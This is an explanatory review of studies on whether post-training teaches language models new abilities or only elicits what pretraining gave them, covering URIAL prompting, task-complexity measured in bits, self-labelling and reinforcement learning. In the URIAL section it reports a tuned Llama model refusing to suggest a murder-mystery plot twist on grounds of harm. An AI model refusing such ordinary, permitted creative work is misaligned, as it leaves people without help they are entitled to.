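Plain examples barely improved on an empty template, so an evaluator who tried only these would have concluded that the base model was far behind the tuned model. Relevant examples, retrieved for each request from a store of 800,000 instructions and responses, did worse than URIAL's three fixed examples in the right style. On ordinary requests, URIAL brought the base model almost level with the tuned one.

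With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than tuning. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version. The base version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for the version with both instruction and preference tuning. The scores did not depend on one particular set of examples. Mistral-7B scored 4.64 with a different set of three, and the large Llama model scored 4.62 with only the renewable-energy example.

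Some individual responses suggest that tuning can hide abilities. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrongly said that Facebook had not changed its corporate name, while the prompted base model correctly said that it had become Meta. The tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, saying that it could not promote harm, while the base model prompted with URIAL offered ten. These cases show that such losses happen, but Lin and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often.

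The scores came mainly from GPT-4, and URIAL's examples imitate the structure of answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, so GPT-4 may have scored the prompted model higher for resembling its own style. Length may also have raised the scores, since URIAL's responses were about 20% longer than Mistral-7B-Instruct's. However, human annotators' pairwise judgements agreed with the GPT-based ones 87.8% of the time.

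In a separate human comparison on 100 of the instructions, annotators preferred Mistral-7B with URIAL 20.0% of the time, preferred Mistral-7B-Instruct 8.9% of the time, and called 71.1% ties. The comparison for the larger Llama model was similar, with 75.1% ties. The high share of ties is stronger evidence that the prompt does about as well as this tuning than that it does better. It may also mean that many of the requests were too easy to show a difference between the systems.

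Prompting did much better here than in the tests by InstructGPT's developers, although the base models, requests and judges were all different. Lin and colleagues also put together the test set themselves, and other researchers have since retested URIAL. Lin and colleagues found that open models, including those with URIAL, lagged behind OpenAI's on coding and mathematics. They say that tuning may still be necessary for those tasks and for agents, which act through several steps on a user's behalf.

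### Whether examples and tuning succeed on the same tasks

If tuning and examples both draw on abilities from pretraining, they should tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych tested this prediction in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025), using public datasets, most of them with answer keys. They instruction-tuned 90 models, all based on Llama 2 or Mistral, typically using 20,000 training examples from 37 datasets. They then compared base models given worked examples in the prompt with tuned models given none. The two sets of scores were statistically significantly correlated across tasks.

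In their results for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the agreement is close only in some cases. All figures are percentages averaged over three tuning runs.

| Task | Chance | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in the tuning data) | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| QNLI (similar tasks in the tuning data) | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| StoryCloze (similar tasks in the tuning data) | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
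| SocialIQA (unlike the tuning data) | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| GSM8K (unlike the tuning data) | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects (unlike the tuning data) | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

The best support for prompting comes from the tasks least like the tuning data. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested six of these, including questions about social situations (SocialIQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). On all six, the base model with examples scored higher than the tuned model without them, though sometimes only slightly. Neither could keep track of shuffled objects. The researchers conclude from these tasks that instruction tuning did not let the model solve anything it could not already solve with examples.

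SNLI, by contrast, asks the model to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The base model scored close to chance when given examples in its prompt, while the tuned model scored 81%. Bigoulaeva and colleagues expected such gaps and call a direct comparison of the scores unfair, because tuning provides far more data about a task than a prompt does.

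QNLI is harder to explain in this way. The tuning data included similar tasks but not QNLI itself, yet the tuned model did better than chance and the base model with examples did not. The scores alone do not show whether tuning taught a skill that carried over to QNLI, or whether the model already had the skill and these examples failed to bring it out.

The correlation is modest evidence, because two capable systems would tend to find the same tasks easy even if they had acquired their abilities in different ways. It also partly reflects the different scales on which the tasks are scored. Translation scores stayed below 34 for every model in the main results, while random guessing earns 50 on several of the classification tasks. The study covers instruction tuning on public datasets, not training on human preferences, so the limit proposed in its title may not apply to other kinds of post-training.

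### Reproducing a tuned model's answers

Two models can get equal scores and still write different responses. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) therefore asked whether a prompted base model could reproduce what a tuned model writes. They tested 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on two sets of questions that have more than one valid answer. ConflictingQA has 434 questions on controversial subjects, and LIMA-OE has 50 open-ended questions from the LIMA collection, many of them requests for advice.

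Lake and colleagues began with the common observation that tuning makes a model's responses less varied. On controversial questions, the base Llama model usually argued for yes in some responses and for no in others. The tuned model more often presented both sides in one long response, and its responses to the same question were much alike. Material found only in the base responses tended to be unhelpful. They conclude that tuning mostly filters the base model's responses and combines their useful content, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

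They then tried to get the same responses from the base models by prompting. They measured the similarity of two responses by reducing each to its set of distinct word stems, leaving out common words such as "the", and dividing the number of shared stems by the total number of distinct stems across both. Two responses with 100 stems each and 50 in common would score 50/150, or 0.33. For each question, they drew five responses from the prompted base model and recorded the highest similarity to a response from the tuned model. They compared this with how similar the tuned model's responses were to one another.

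With the most informative prompt tested, the base Llama model's similarity to the tuned model was 0.33 on LIMA-OE, and the tuned model's similarity to itself was 0.34. On ConflictingQA the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. By this measure, the base model's best response was nearly as close to a tuned response as another tuned response would have been.

That prompt contained examples and a hint, which was GPT-4's summary of the tuned model's own answer to the question. The summary in the prompt's example about renewable energy lists solar, wind, hydroelectric, geothermal and biomass power, along with tidal energy, hydrogen fuel cells and other sources. A base model given such a summary has to expand it in the right style, but it does not have to decide what to include. Success therefore shows that the base model can write the response when the content is supplied.

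Taking the best of five attempts also helps the base model. On ConflictingQA, its average attempt with the summary scored 0.25, well below the tuned model's 0.36. Someone without the tuned model's answer would not know which of the five attempts was closest to it. Lake and colleagues wanted to know whether the base model could produce such responses at all, and the best attempt is a sensible measure of that, but a much weaker measure of how reliably it produces them. Shared vocabulary is also a rough measure of content, since two responses can use the same words to reach opposite conclusions.

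The prompts without these summaries are better evidence for the value of prompting. One contained three similar questions with the tuned model's answers, but no information about its answer to the question being asked. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the Llama responses as follows.

| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | ConflictingQA | LIMA-OE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, template only | 2.21 | 3.08 |
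| Base model, URIAL | 4.00 | 4.34 |
| Base model, similar questions with tuned answers | 4.41 | 4.74 |
| Base model, examples with summaries | 4.38 | 4.60 |
| Tuned chat model | 4.78 | 4.94 |

The prompt with similar questions gave no hint about the particular answer, but it closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the bare base model and the tuned one. Adding summaries made the responses more like the tuned model's, but no more helpful. The tuned model remained ahead, and its lead was larger on depth than on helpfulness, perhaps partly because it wrote longer responses. These results come from small models and two sets of English questions, from which Lake and colleagues largely excluded coding, rewriting and summarising.

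### Whether a prompt exists and whether anyone could find it

Lake and colleagues argue that if a prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, it is reasonable to say that the model has it. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim about how hard such a prompt is to find, because a suitable prompt can exist even if hardly any user would think of it.

A prompt can contain the answer, so finding one that works shows little unless its content is restricted. One sensible restriction is that the author must fix the prompt before seeing the question. URIAL meets this restriction, but the summaries in Lake and colleagues' most informative prompt do not. Their prompts with similar questions fall in between, because software selects the examples after the question arrives, but those examples answer other questions.

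A fixed prompt also adds little information. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token carries at most about 15 bits, and URIAL's 1,011 tokens hold at most about two kilobytes. That is very little for teaching a model to answer 1,000 varied requests, and most of it concerns the manner of the answers. A separate summary for every question, by contrast, adds more information with each question. URIAL is therefore better evidence that ordinary assistant behaviour is latent in a base model, even though Lake and colleagues imitated a tuned model more closely.

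URIAL was easier to find because tuned models already existed. Lin and colleagues had studied the words on which tuned and base models differ. They had also noticed that ChatGPT and similar models often answer in lists, which they attribute to training on human feedback, and they wrote their examples as lists. In effect, they used some of what other developers had learnt from preference tuning. Nobody had ChatGPT to imitate when OpenAI made its claim in January 2022. URIAL's success shows that a short prompt can reproduce much of the effect of preference tuning, but not that people working only with prompts would have arrived at the same style.

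Once somebody has found such a prompt, though, anyone can reuse it. A user who wants a general assistant can copy URIAL without knowing why it works. A specialised task may need new examples, which a model might be able to write. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tuned a model to write two examples of a task before answering, then gave its examples to the base model. On the mathematics problems, the base model scored 0.7% without examples, 52.0% with the machine-written ones and 58.2% with real ones. This method saves users from finding examples themselves, but it again relies on a tuned model.

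If a prompt fixed in advance works on many new questions, that is good evidence that the model already had the ability. If a prompt fails, the model may lack the ability, or the prompt may be poor. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 3.18 with plain examples and 4.33 with URIAL, and the first score gave no indication of how much better another prompt could do.

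## The case that tuning teaches, and how teaching is told from eliciting

If tuning only selects a format and style, its benefits should end soon after the model has picked up the format. But on tasks with answer keys, researchers have found that scores often keep rising long after the responses look right. Tuning therefore does more than change the style, but it may only make the model more reliable at something it could already do, rather than teach it something new.

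### Style settles early and reasoning does not

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples, from 100 to 10,000 or as many as the dataset held. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), programming, following detailed instructions, and answering two-step questions, such as what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The model has to identify Shirley Temple and then recall her career.

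*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* reports that accuracy followed a power law in the number of examples, so every tenfold increase in data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. This trend must end eventually because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but scores kept rising over the range tested. Larger models gained more from extra data than smaller ones. The researchers also tried the mathematics models on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems, to check that the models were not just recalling test questions from pretraining, and saw a similar trend.

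To see what was improving, they then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the Llama 3 models' wrong answers by type of error. They did this for the base model and after training on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. The training answers broke each problem into smaller questions and ended with a marked final answer, so it was easy to see whether a model had learnt the format. Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling.

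Raghavendra and colleagues add that the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correlations appear to rest on only four stages of training. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem also nearly always contains a reasoning or arithmetic error, so total mistakes and reasoning errors would fall together whatever the cause.

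A further experiment held the amount of data constant. The researchers tuned one copy of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, on the 1,000 general examples from LIMA and another on 1,000 examples of the task. The LIMA version got 14.7% of the mathematics problems right and the task version 46.5%. On the two-step questions, they got 21% and 36%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the mathematics problems, it rated the LIMA version better 84.4% of the time and the task version better 0.24% of the time. On the two-step questions it rated the task version better, by 57% to 20%, so a judge's ratings are not always this misleading. But much of the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis consists of win rates on open-ended requests, and a model can evidently win such comparisons while getting most of its answers wrong.

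These experiments don't show what a good prompt would have done, because they compare tuned models with one another and with a base model that had no worked examples. They also don't distinguish a new ability from an existing one made more reliable. Raghavendra and colleagues leave that question open, writing that models can improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively" during post-training.

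### Facts from after pretraining

Another part of the hypothesis is that a model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining. To test this, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the pretraining data of their Llama 3 model ended, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. For example, one direct question was which artist had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023 (Miley Cyrus), and the matching two-step question was who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

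They compared the base model with a version they had first tuned, using only older material, to answer questions in steps. Each model then received the news either through further tuning or in its prompt. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| How the model received the news | Base, direct | Base, two-step | Step-tuned, direct | Step-tuned, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
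| By further tuning | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| In the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

Tuning can add facts. The jump from 8% to 65% overstates the effect because the direct questions were in the tuning data, but the base model also improved on the two-step questions, which were not in that data. InstructGPT's tuning data contained few facts of this kind, so this result is more a reason to reword the hypothesis than an explanation of why assistants became more helpful.

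The last row is more relevant to whether tuning teaches skills. When the prompt included the event, earlier practice on older questions raised two-step accuracy from 34% to 71%. The researchers conclude that this practice made the model better at reasoning with new information.

Some of the gain looks more like readiness to answer than a new skill. The base model got only 49% of the direct questions right even though the answer was in its prompt, and it could almost certainly copy out a name. When the researchers instead tuned the base model on the LIMA examples, which give general practice in answering but don't specifically train this kind of reasoning, its two-step score with the event in the prompt rose from 34% to 48%, more than a third of the improvement. The rest may be a new skill, or it may come from practice with questions built exactly like the test's. With only 100 questions,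 small differences mean little, and the step-tuned model's 32% without any news suggests that it could guess some of the answers or had seen them before.

### What the output layer alone can recover

Another way to separate style from skill is to restrict which part of the model tuning may change. A language model passes text through many layers that combine information from different parts of the text, and then an output layer turns the final internal state into a score for every possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) reason that changing the output layer can alter which words a model favours in a given state, but not how it arrives at that state. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, they call the effects of tuning that such a change can recover "superficial knowledge", and the rest deep.

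The base model computes an internal state f(x) from a text x and multiplies it by its output-layer matrix W, so the scores for the next token are W f(x). The researchers kept f fixed and added an adjustment ΔW to the matrix, which made the scores (W + ΔW) f(x). They trained ΔW to bring the base model's probabilities as close as possible to the tuned chat model's at every token. They imitated the chat model rather than training on fresh answers so that ΔW would not pick up anything the chat model had not learnt.

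They compared this with the base model, URIAL, and tuning on the LIMA examples. All figures are percentages, and lower is better in the last two columns.

| Llama 2 | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 13B | True and informative, 7B | True and informative, 13B | Harmful answers, 7B | Harmful answers, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 6.6 | 34 | 23 | 66 | 80 |
| Base with URIAL | 4.9 | 17.7 | 41 | 50 | 7 | 5 |
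| Base tuned on LIMA | 5.8 | 11.4 | 42 | 51 | 84 | 82 |
| New output layer only | 14.0 | 22.6 | 66 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned chat model | 23.0 | 32.4 | 68 | 71 | 0 | 0 |

The new output layer alone stopped the harmful answers completely. On average, it also recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. Its predictions came closest to the chat model's in the first ten or so tokens of a response, and a gap remained after that. This pattern fits Lin and colleagues' finding that tuned and base models differ most at the start of a response.

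Chen and colleagues illustrate the gap with a problem about a bakery order of 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it worked step by step and correctly found the costs of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model reached the right total, $694. The new output layer therefore supplied most of what the base model needed by getting it to begin "To find the total cost", but could not correct the addition.

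A single addition mistake is poor evidence that the base model cannot add. The model may be able to add, but unreliably, and this comparison does not measure how often it would succeed in several attempts.

The larger difficulty is that the location of a change is a poor guide to how much information tuning supplied. The part of the gain that the output layer could not recover must depend on changes in earlier layers, but those changes might be very small. A few-shot prompt also affects what the earlier layers compute, because the model processes the examples along with the question, so a prompt can bring out abilities that count as "deep" on this definition without teaching much. Conversely, the output layer of the smaller Llama 2 model contains about 131 million numbers, so changes there could add a great deal of new information.

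### Counting the added information in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the amount directly, with a quantity they call task complexity. They define a task T by its possible inputs, how often each input occurs and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of reaching a score δ with access to a model is then

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

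where θ stands for the model's weights, P_θ for a program P that can use them, and len(P) for the length of the program in bits. In words, it is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it may use the model. Without a model, a program that solved school mathematics problems would be very long, because it would have to interpret English, plan a solution and calculate. With a capable model available, it might only need to load the model and present each problem in the right form. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task.

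On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many tasks that are complex by themselves become simple once a program has access to a pretrained model. It also makes prompts, training data and changed weights comparable, because each can be written as a program:

- For a prompt, the program stores the compressed prompt and puts it before every question.
- For training data, it stores compressed examples, tunes the model on them when it runs, and then answers the questions.
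- For an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, it stores the trained weights themselves.

The length includes the Python script and whatever the script stores, but not standard software libraries. Adapter weights usually take 16 bits each. The program compresses text using the model's own predictions, so the number of bits the text takes depends on the model. A token to which the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Examples that the model could nearly have predicted therefore add very little to the length. This makes length a sensible measure of how much a lesson teaches, since it mainly counts what the model did not already predict.

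The researchers tried many programs of each kind on three open base models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo 3 in two sizes (7 billion and 32 billion). Without any adaptation, these models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of only 4,358 bits (545 bytes), about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, raised the larger Olmo 3 to 72.2%. If this program used a prompt, as the shortest ones mostly did, the script for the prompting methods took up 3,704 of those bits and the prompt itself only about 650. A program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard score for how closely a translation matches a reference.

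In general, prompts made the shortest programs and brought modest gains. Training on a subset of the data gave higher scores but took more bits, and adapters made the longest programs. The smaller Olmo 3 model needed a program of about 5 million bits, or a little over 600 kilobytes, to reach its best mathematics score of 67.6%. For the post-trained version of the same model, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference.

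### What the program lengths can settle

Given these results, Vergara-Browne and colleagues can reply to both earlier studies that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. Raghavendra's group had taken the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should be enough to reach a model's best performance. The larger Olmo 3 reached 72.2% with 4,358 bits but needed about 1.2 million to reach 78.4%, so the last six points took roughly 275 times as much information as everything before them. We should therefore expect the score to keep rising with more data, even if most of the performance required very little information.

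The reply to Chen's group is that an output layer stores new information inefficiently. When Vergara-Browne's team retrained only the output layer of the smaller Olmo 3, the resulting program was longer than others they had found and scored worse on mathematics. So a skill may need little new information even if retraining the output layer cannot recover it.

I think both replies succeed, but the first one concedes something.

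The revised hypothesis is only that a small program can get good results from a pretrained model on many tasks. It leaves the remaining gains to tuning, and supporters of the third view say that models achieve those gains by learning. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a score of 72% or 78% is the better test of having the ability.

The lengths are also limited as evidence because they are only upper bounds. Nobody can prove that a shorter program does not exist, and some of the bounds are probably very loose. SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes, which is roughly the size of a complete copy of the model's weights. A program that stored the training data and repeated the training might do as well at less than a thousandth of the length, since the largest dataset was about 30 million bits.

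The figures for post-trained models need even more care, because the post-training data included material for both GSM8K and the instruction-following test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain why short programs were enough. They interpret the drop in program length as post-training eliciting what the model learnt in pretraining, but a model that had just been taught mathematics would also need only a short prompt to show it. The program length does not include what post-training supplied, which for Olmo 3 came from some 180 gigabytes of data. SmolLM3's best mathematics score rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after it, and no program the researchers tried took the base model that high. The extra 24 points are more likely to reflect teaching than the performance the base model could already reach.

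Finally, the definition puts no limit on how long a program may run. AlphaZero's game rules and self-play procedure would fit into a short program, yet they turned an untrained network into a very strong player. The ability to play would therefore take very few bits to add, but few people would say that the untrained network already had it. A short program shows that the model needed little outside information, but does not by itself show that the ability was already there. This matters most for methods where a model produces its own training material.

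### Training a model on its own labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) developed one such method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They tune a base model on its own labels, without external correct answers. If the model improves as much as it does with correct labels, the correct labels can't have added much to the abilities it already had.

Their main tasks ask the model to judge an answer, not to write one. It has to decide whether a solution to a GSM8K problem is correct, whether an answer to a question about a common misconception is true (from a test called TruthfulQA), or which of two responses to a request is more helpful and harmless (from a dataset called Alpaca). The method searches for a set of labels with a high value of

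U = α · P − I

P measures how well the labels predict one another. For each example, the researchers put all the other labelled examples in the base model's prompt and take the log probability the model assigns to that example's label. P is the sum of these values. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

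One illustration uses four statements about harmlessness. Two compare lying with honesty, and two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code. The statements in each pair make opposite claims about which option is more harmless, so only one can be true. If the labels favor honesty and correct code, a base model can easily predict them from one another because they follow a single idea of harmlessness. Mixed labels, such as ones that favor honesty and cheating, would be harder to predict.

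The search starts from about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, assigns the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if U rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels. The researchers then tune the model on the finished labels.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models after tuning on labels from different sources. The reference labels are correct answers except in the last row, where each comes from a single human annotator.

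| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Recognising true answers | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| Choosing the better response | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

The blog task is useful because human annotators got only about 60% right, so human supervision probably couldn't have taught the model to reach 80%. Labels that were just as accurate as the model's own but had randomly placed errors worked less well, perhaps because the model's errors are at least consistent with how it understands the task.

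Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method could not do. They supposed that someone likes poems that mention the sun, and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. Using labels it had made itself, the model did no better than guessing. It could easily detect the word "sun", but nothing in the unlabelled poems showed that the word mattered. Unlike self-labelling, an outside label can supply this kind of information.

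In a larger experiment, the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of responses. A reward model trained on those labels was then used to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. This suggests that preference labels for ordinary conversation mostly contain information that a strong base model already represents. However, the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they don't measure how people would have rated the assistants.

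*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects this to program length. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, a starting estimate of which behaviours are likely, and shows that the most coherent set of behaviours is the one with the shortest description under that prior. Self-labelling then amounts to choosing the answers that take the fewest extra bits to describe, given the pretrained model.

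### How much simpler methods achieve

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including Fabien Roger, who had worked on the original study, repeated these tests with much simpler methods in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. They first put a few examples with random labels in the base model's prompt. Across the datasets, this closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between prompting with the question alone and prompting with many correctly labelled examples. On the Alpaca comparisons, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of a prompt with correct labels.

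Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so examples that carry them can only have shown the model what kind of question it faced and what form the answer should take. Most of the apparent gain from correct labels on these tasks therefore came from making the model ready to answer. An exception was checking mathematics solutions, where the model levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with correct ones.

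The researchers then fed the model's answers from one round back into the prompt as examples for the next, and removed contradictions between rounds. With prompting alone, this closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Tuning on labels made this way closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap for tuned models.

When they ran the original method's published code, the accuracy of the labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also found that the original prompts ended in a stray space, which may have lowered the scores of the simple baselines. On TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions relied on the correct answers. It grouped all the answers to a question that shared the same true label, so if one was obviously false, the model could infer that the others in its group were false too. The original result on that dataset therefore relies more on outside information than it appears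 to. The simpler methods share this problem because they used the same rule there for comparison.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that with about 2,000 training examples, tuning on labels the model made itself worked nearly as well as tuning on correct ones. With about 30,000, correct labels gained roughly another 10 points on the two datasets large enough to test, while self-made labels mostly gained nothing or sent accuracy down to near chance. They think the larger runs probably taught the model something new. This fits the continued improvement that Raghavendra and colleagues saw, and is better evidence of teaching because it compares correct labels with the best the model could do without them. It does not rule out elicitation, since a better way of producing labels might close this gap too.

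A model's failure at self-labelling is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several self-labelling methods on harder datasets. One test used political statements that varied in both truth and political leaning. Most methods picked out the leaning even when the model was prompted to judge truth. In other tests, adding extra punctuation to some mathematics solutions, or a character who agreed with them, made the methods less accurate at finding the correct ones. No method was reliable on all the datasets. A model may be able to tell true statements from false ones and still produce labels that track a more conspicuous feature. A few correct labels could then help a lot just by showing which distinction is wanted.

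### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also trains a model on its own attempts, though an outside check decides which ones to reward. Researchers disagree about whether it extends a base model's ability or only sharpens it, and they usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Yue and colleagues (2025) in which base models caught up with their trained versions when k was large, which suggests that training mainly made existing solutions more frequent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard training might stop there because a model that never solves a problem never receives a reward to learn from. The paper argues that a curriculum can get past this limit, and that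 a model has gained reasoning capacity if it solves problems that the base model could not solve in the same large number of attempts. A small experiment by Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, shows how much the results can depend on format. With two attempts per problem, a model with 1 billion parameters solved 35.0% of GSM8K after reinforcement learning alone, and 60.7% when the researchers had first tuned it on correct solutions. When they had instead tuned it on eight short, incorrect sums, it solved 69.3%. The wrong sums can't have taught it arithmetic, so they must have helped by showing it how to lay out an answer. The rest of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, but these scores do not show whether the base model could have found the same solutions in many more attempts. For standard methods, the evidence favours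 sharpening, although a very large k overstates the base model's ability, since even random guessing eventually produces a right answer.

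## Whether the gap remains when prompting gets the same data and effort

InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 with a quickly written prefix could have come from the method, the data or the effort. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They retested URIAL, the fixed prompt with three examples, on more models and a harder test, tried to improve the prompt, and then compared prompting with instruction tuning on the same examples.

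### URIAL on a harder test

Their main test was MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories: writing, roleplay, humanities, science, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up, so the model has to carry on a short conversation. GPT-4 scores both answers, usually from 1 to 10. MT-Bench made up only 8% of Lin and colleagues' test set for URIAL.

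Zhao and colleagues prompted each base model with URIAL and compared it with the tuned version released by the same developer. The table shows seven of their nine pairs.

| Model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, first turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 5.55 | 8.06 | 7.21 |
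| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 7.14 | 8.78 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

The URIAL prompt came close to tuning only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their experiments. The result also depended on the test. The smallest Llama 2 model did almost as well with URIAL as its tuned version on Lin and colleagues' questions, but on the first turn of MT-Bench it scored 5.75, compared with 7.14 for the tuned version.

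Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model's first-turn score rose from 7.37 to 8.96, while the prompted base model's score hardly changed. Meta's later post-training may have been much better. But URIAL's examples may suit the newer base models less well, since nobody chose them for those models. Zhao and colleagues think this could explain part of the gap.

The results for GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 before post-training, suggest that the prompt was at least partly responsible. Over both turns, GPT-4-Base scored 5.93 on humanities questions, while Llama-2-7B scored 8.08 with the same URIAL prompt. GPT-4-Base is very unlikely to have learned less about history or literature than a model with 7 billion parameters, so URIAL must have failed to bring out much of its ability. In mathematics, by contrast, it scored 5.98, not far below the tuned GPT-4's 6.80. Each category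 has only about ten questions, so these figures are rough.

### How the software picks each word

Separate software picks each token from the model's probabilities, a step called decoding. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable token. At a temperature of 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it occasionally draws a very unlikely one, and the model has to continue from there. A setting called top-p can exclude the least likely tokens from the draw. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, which helps stop a base model from looping.

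Lin and colleagues ran URIAL at temperature 0 with a repetition penalty of 1.15, whereas MT-Bench by default uses no penalty and varies the temperature by category. Zhao and colleagues found that with URIAL's settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no prompt beyond the question. Adding URIAL raised this only to 7.00. The decoding settings alone therefore produced much of the performance that a reader might credit to URIAL's three examples.

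The base model alone was sensitive to temperature. With URIAL, it did about equally well at nearly every setting but worse with unrestricted sampling at temperature 1, while the tuned model did well at all of them. So tuning, and to a lesser extent prompting, improves reliability by making good answers less dependent on sampling settings. An evaluator who runs both models at settings that suit only the tuned one will overestimate the gap in ability.

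The examples do matter. Zhao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an automatic judge compares responses to 805 requests with those from GPT-4-Turbo and corrects for length. Mistral-7B-v0.2 won 2.9% of these comparisons without examples and 12.0% with a single good one. Apparently, a response can earn a respectable mark when graded alone and still lose almost every time to a strong competitor.

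### Attempts to improve the prompt

Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of URIAL mattered. Removing the written rules for the assistant made no clear difference. Removing the three example questions but keeping their answers lowered Mistral-7B-v0.2's score only from 6.99 to 6.94. But shifting the answers by one, so that each followed the wrong question, lowered the score to 5.04, well below the 6.52 the model got with no examples in this experiment. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell to 2.13 with six mismatched examples.

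Random labels did much less harm in Shrivastava and colleagues' classification tasks. A misplaced essay, unlike a wrong label, is unrelated to the question before it, and a capable model may well continue the pattern of unrelated answers.

Zhao and colleagues then added more examples, drawn at random from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 requests and answers that other researchers had produced with GPT-4-Turbo. Each request combines two skills, such as designing a training programme and using digital tools. Mistral's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, held about 50 examples, and Llama-3.1-8B's held up to 250.

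First-turn scores rose with the first 10 to 30 examples and then levelled off. Llama's score fell slightly beyond 100 examples, so it was not limited by how many examples fit in the prompt. On AlpacaEval, Llama won 11.6% of comparisons with 3 examples, 15.1% with 10 and 15.5% with 50.

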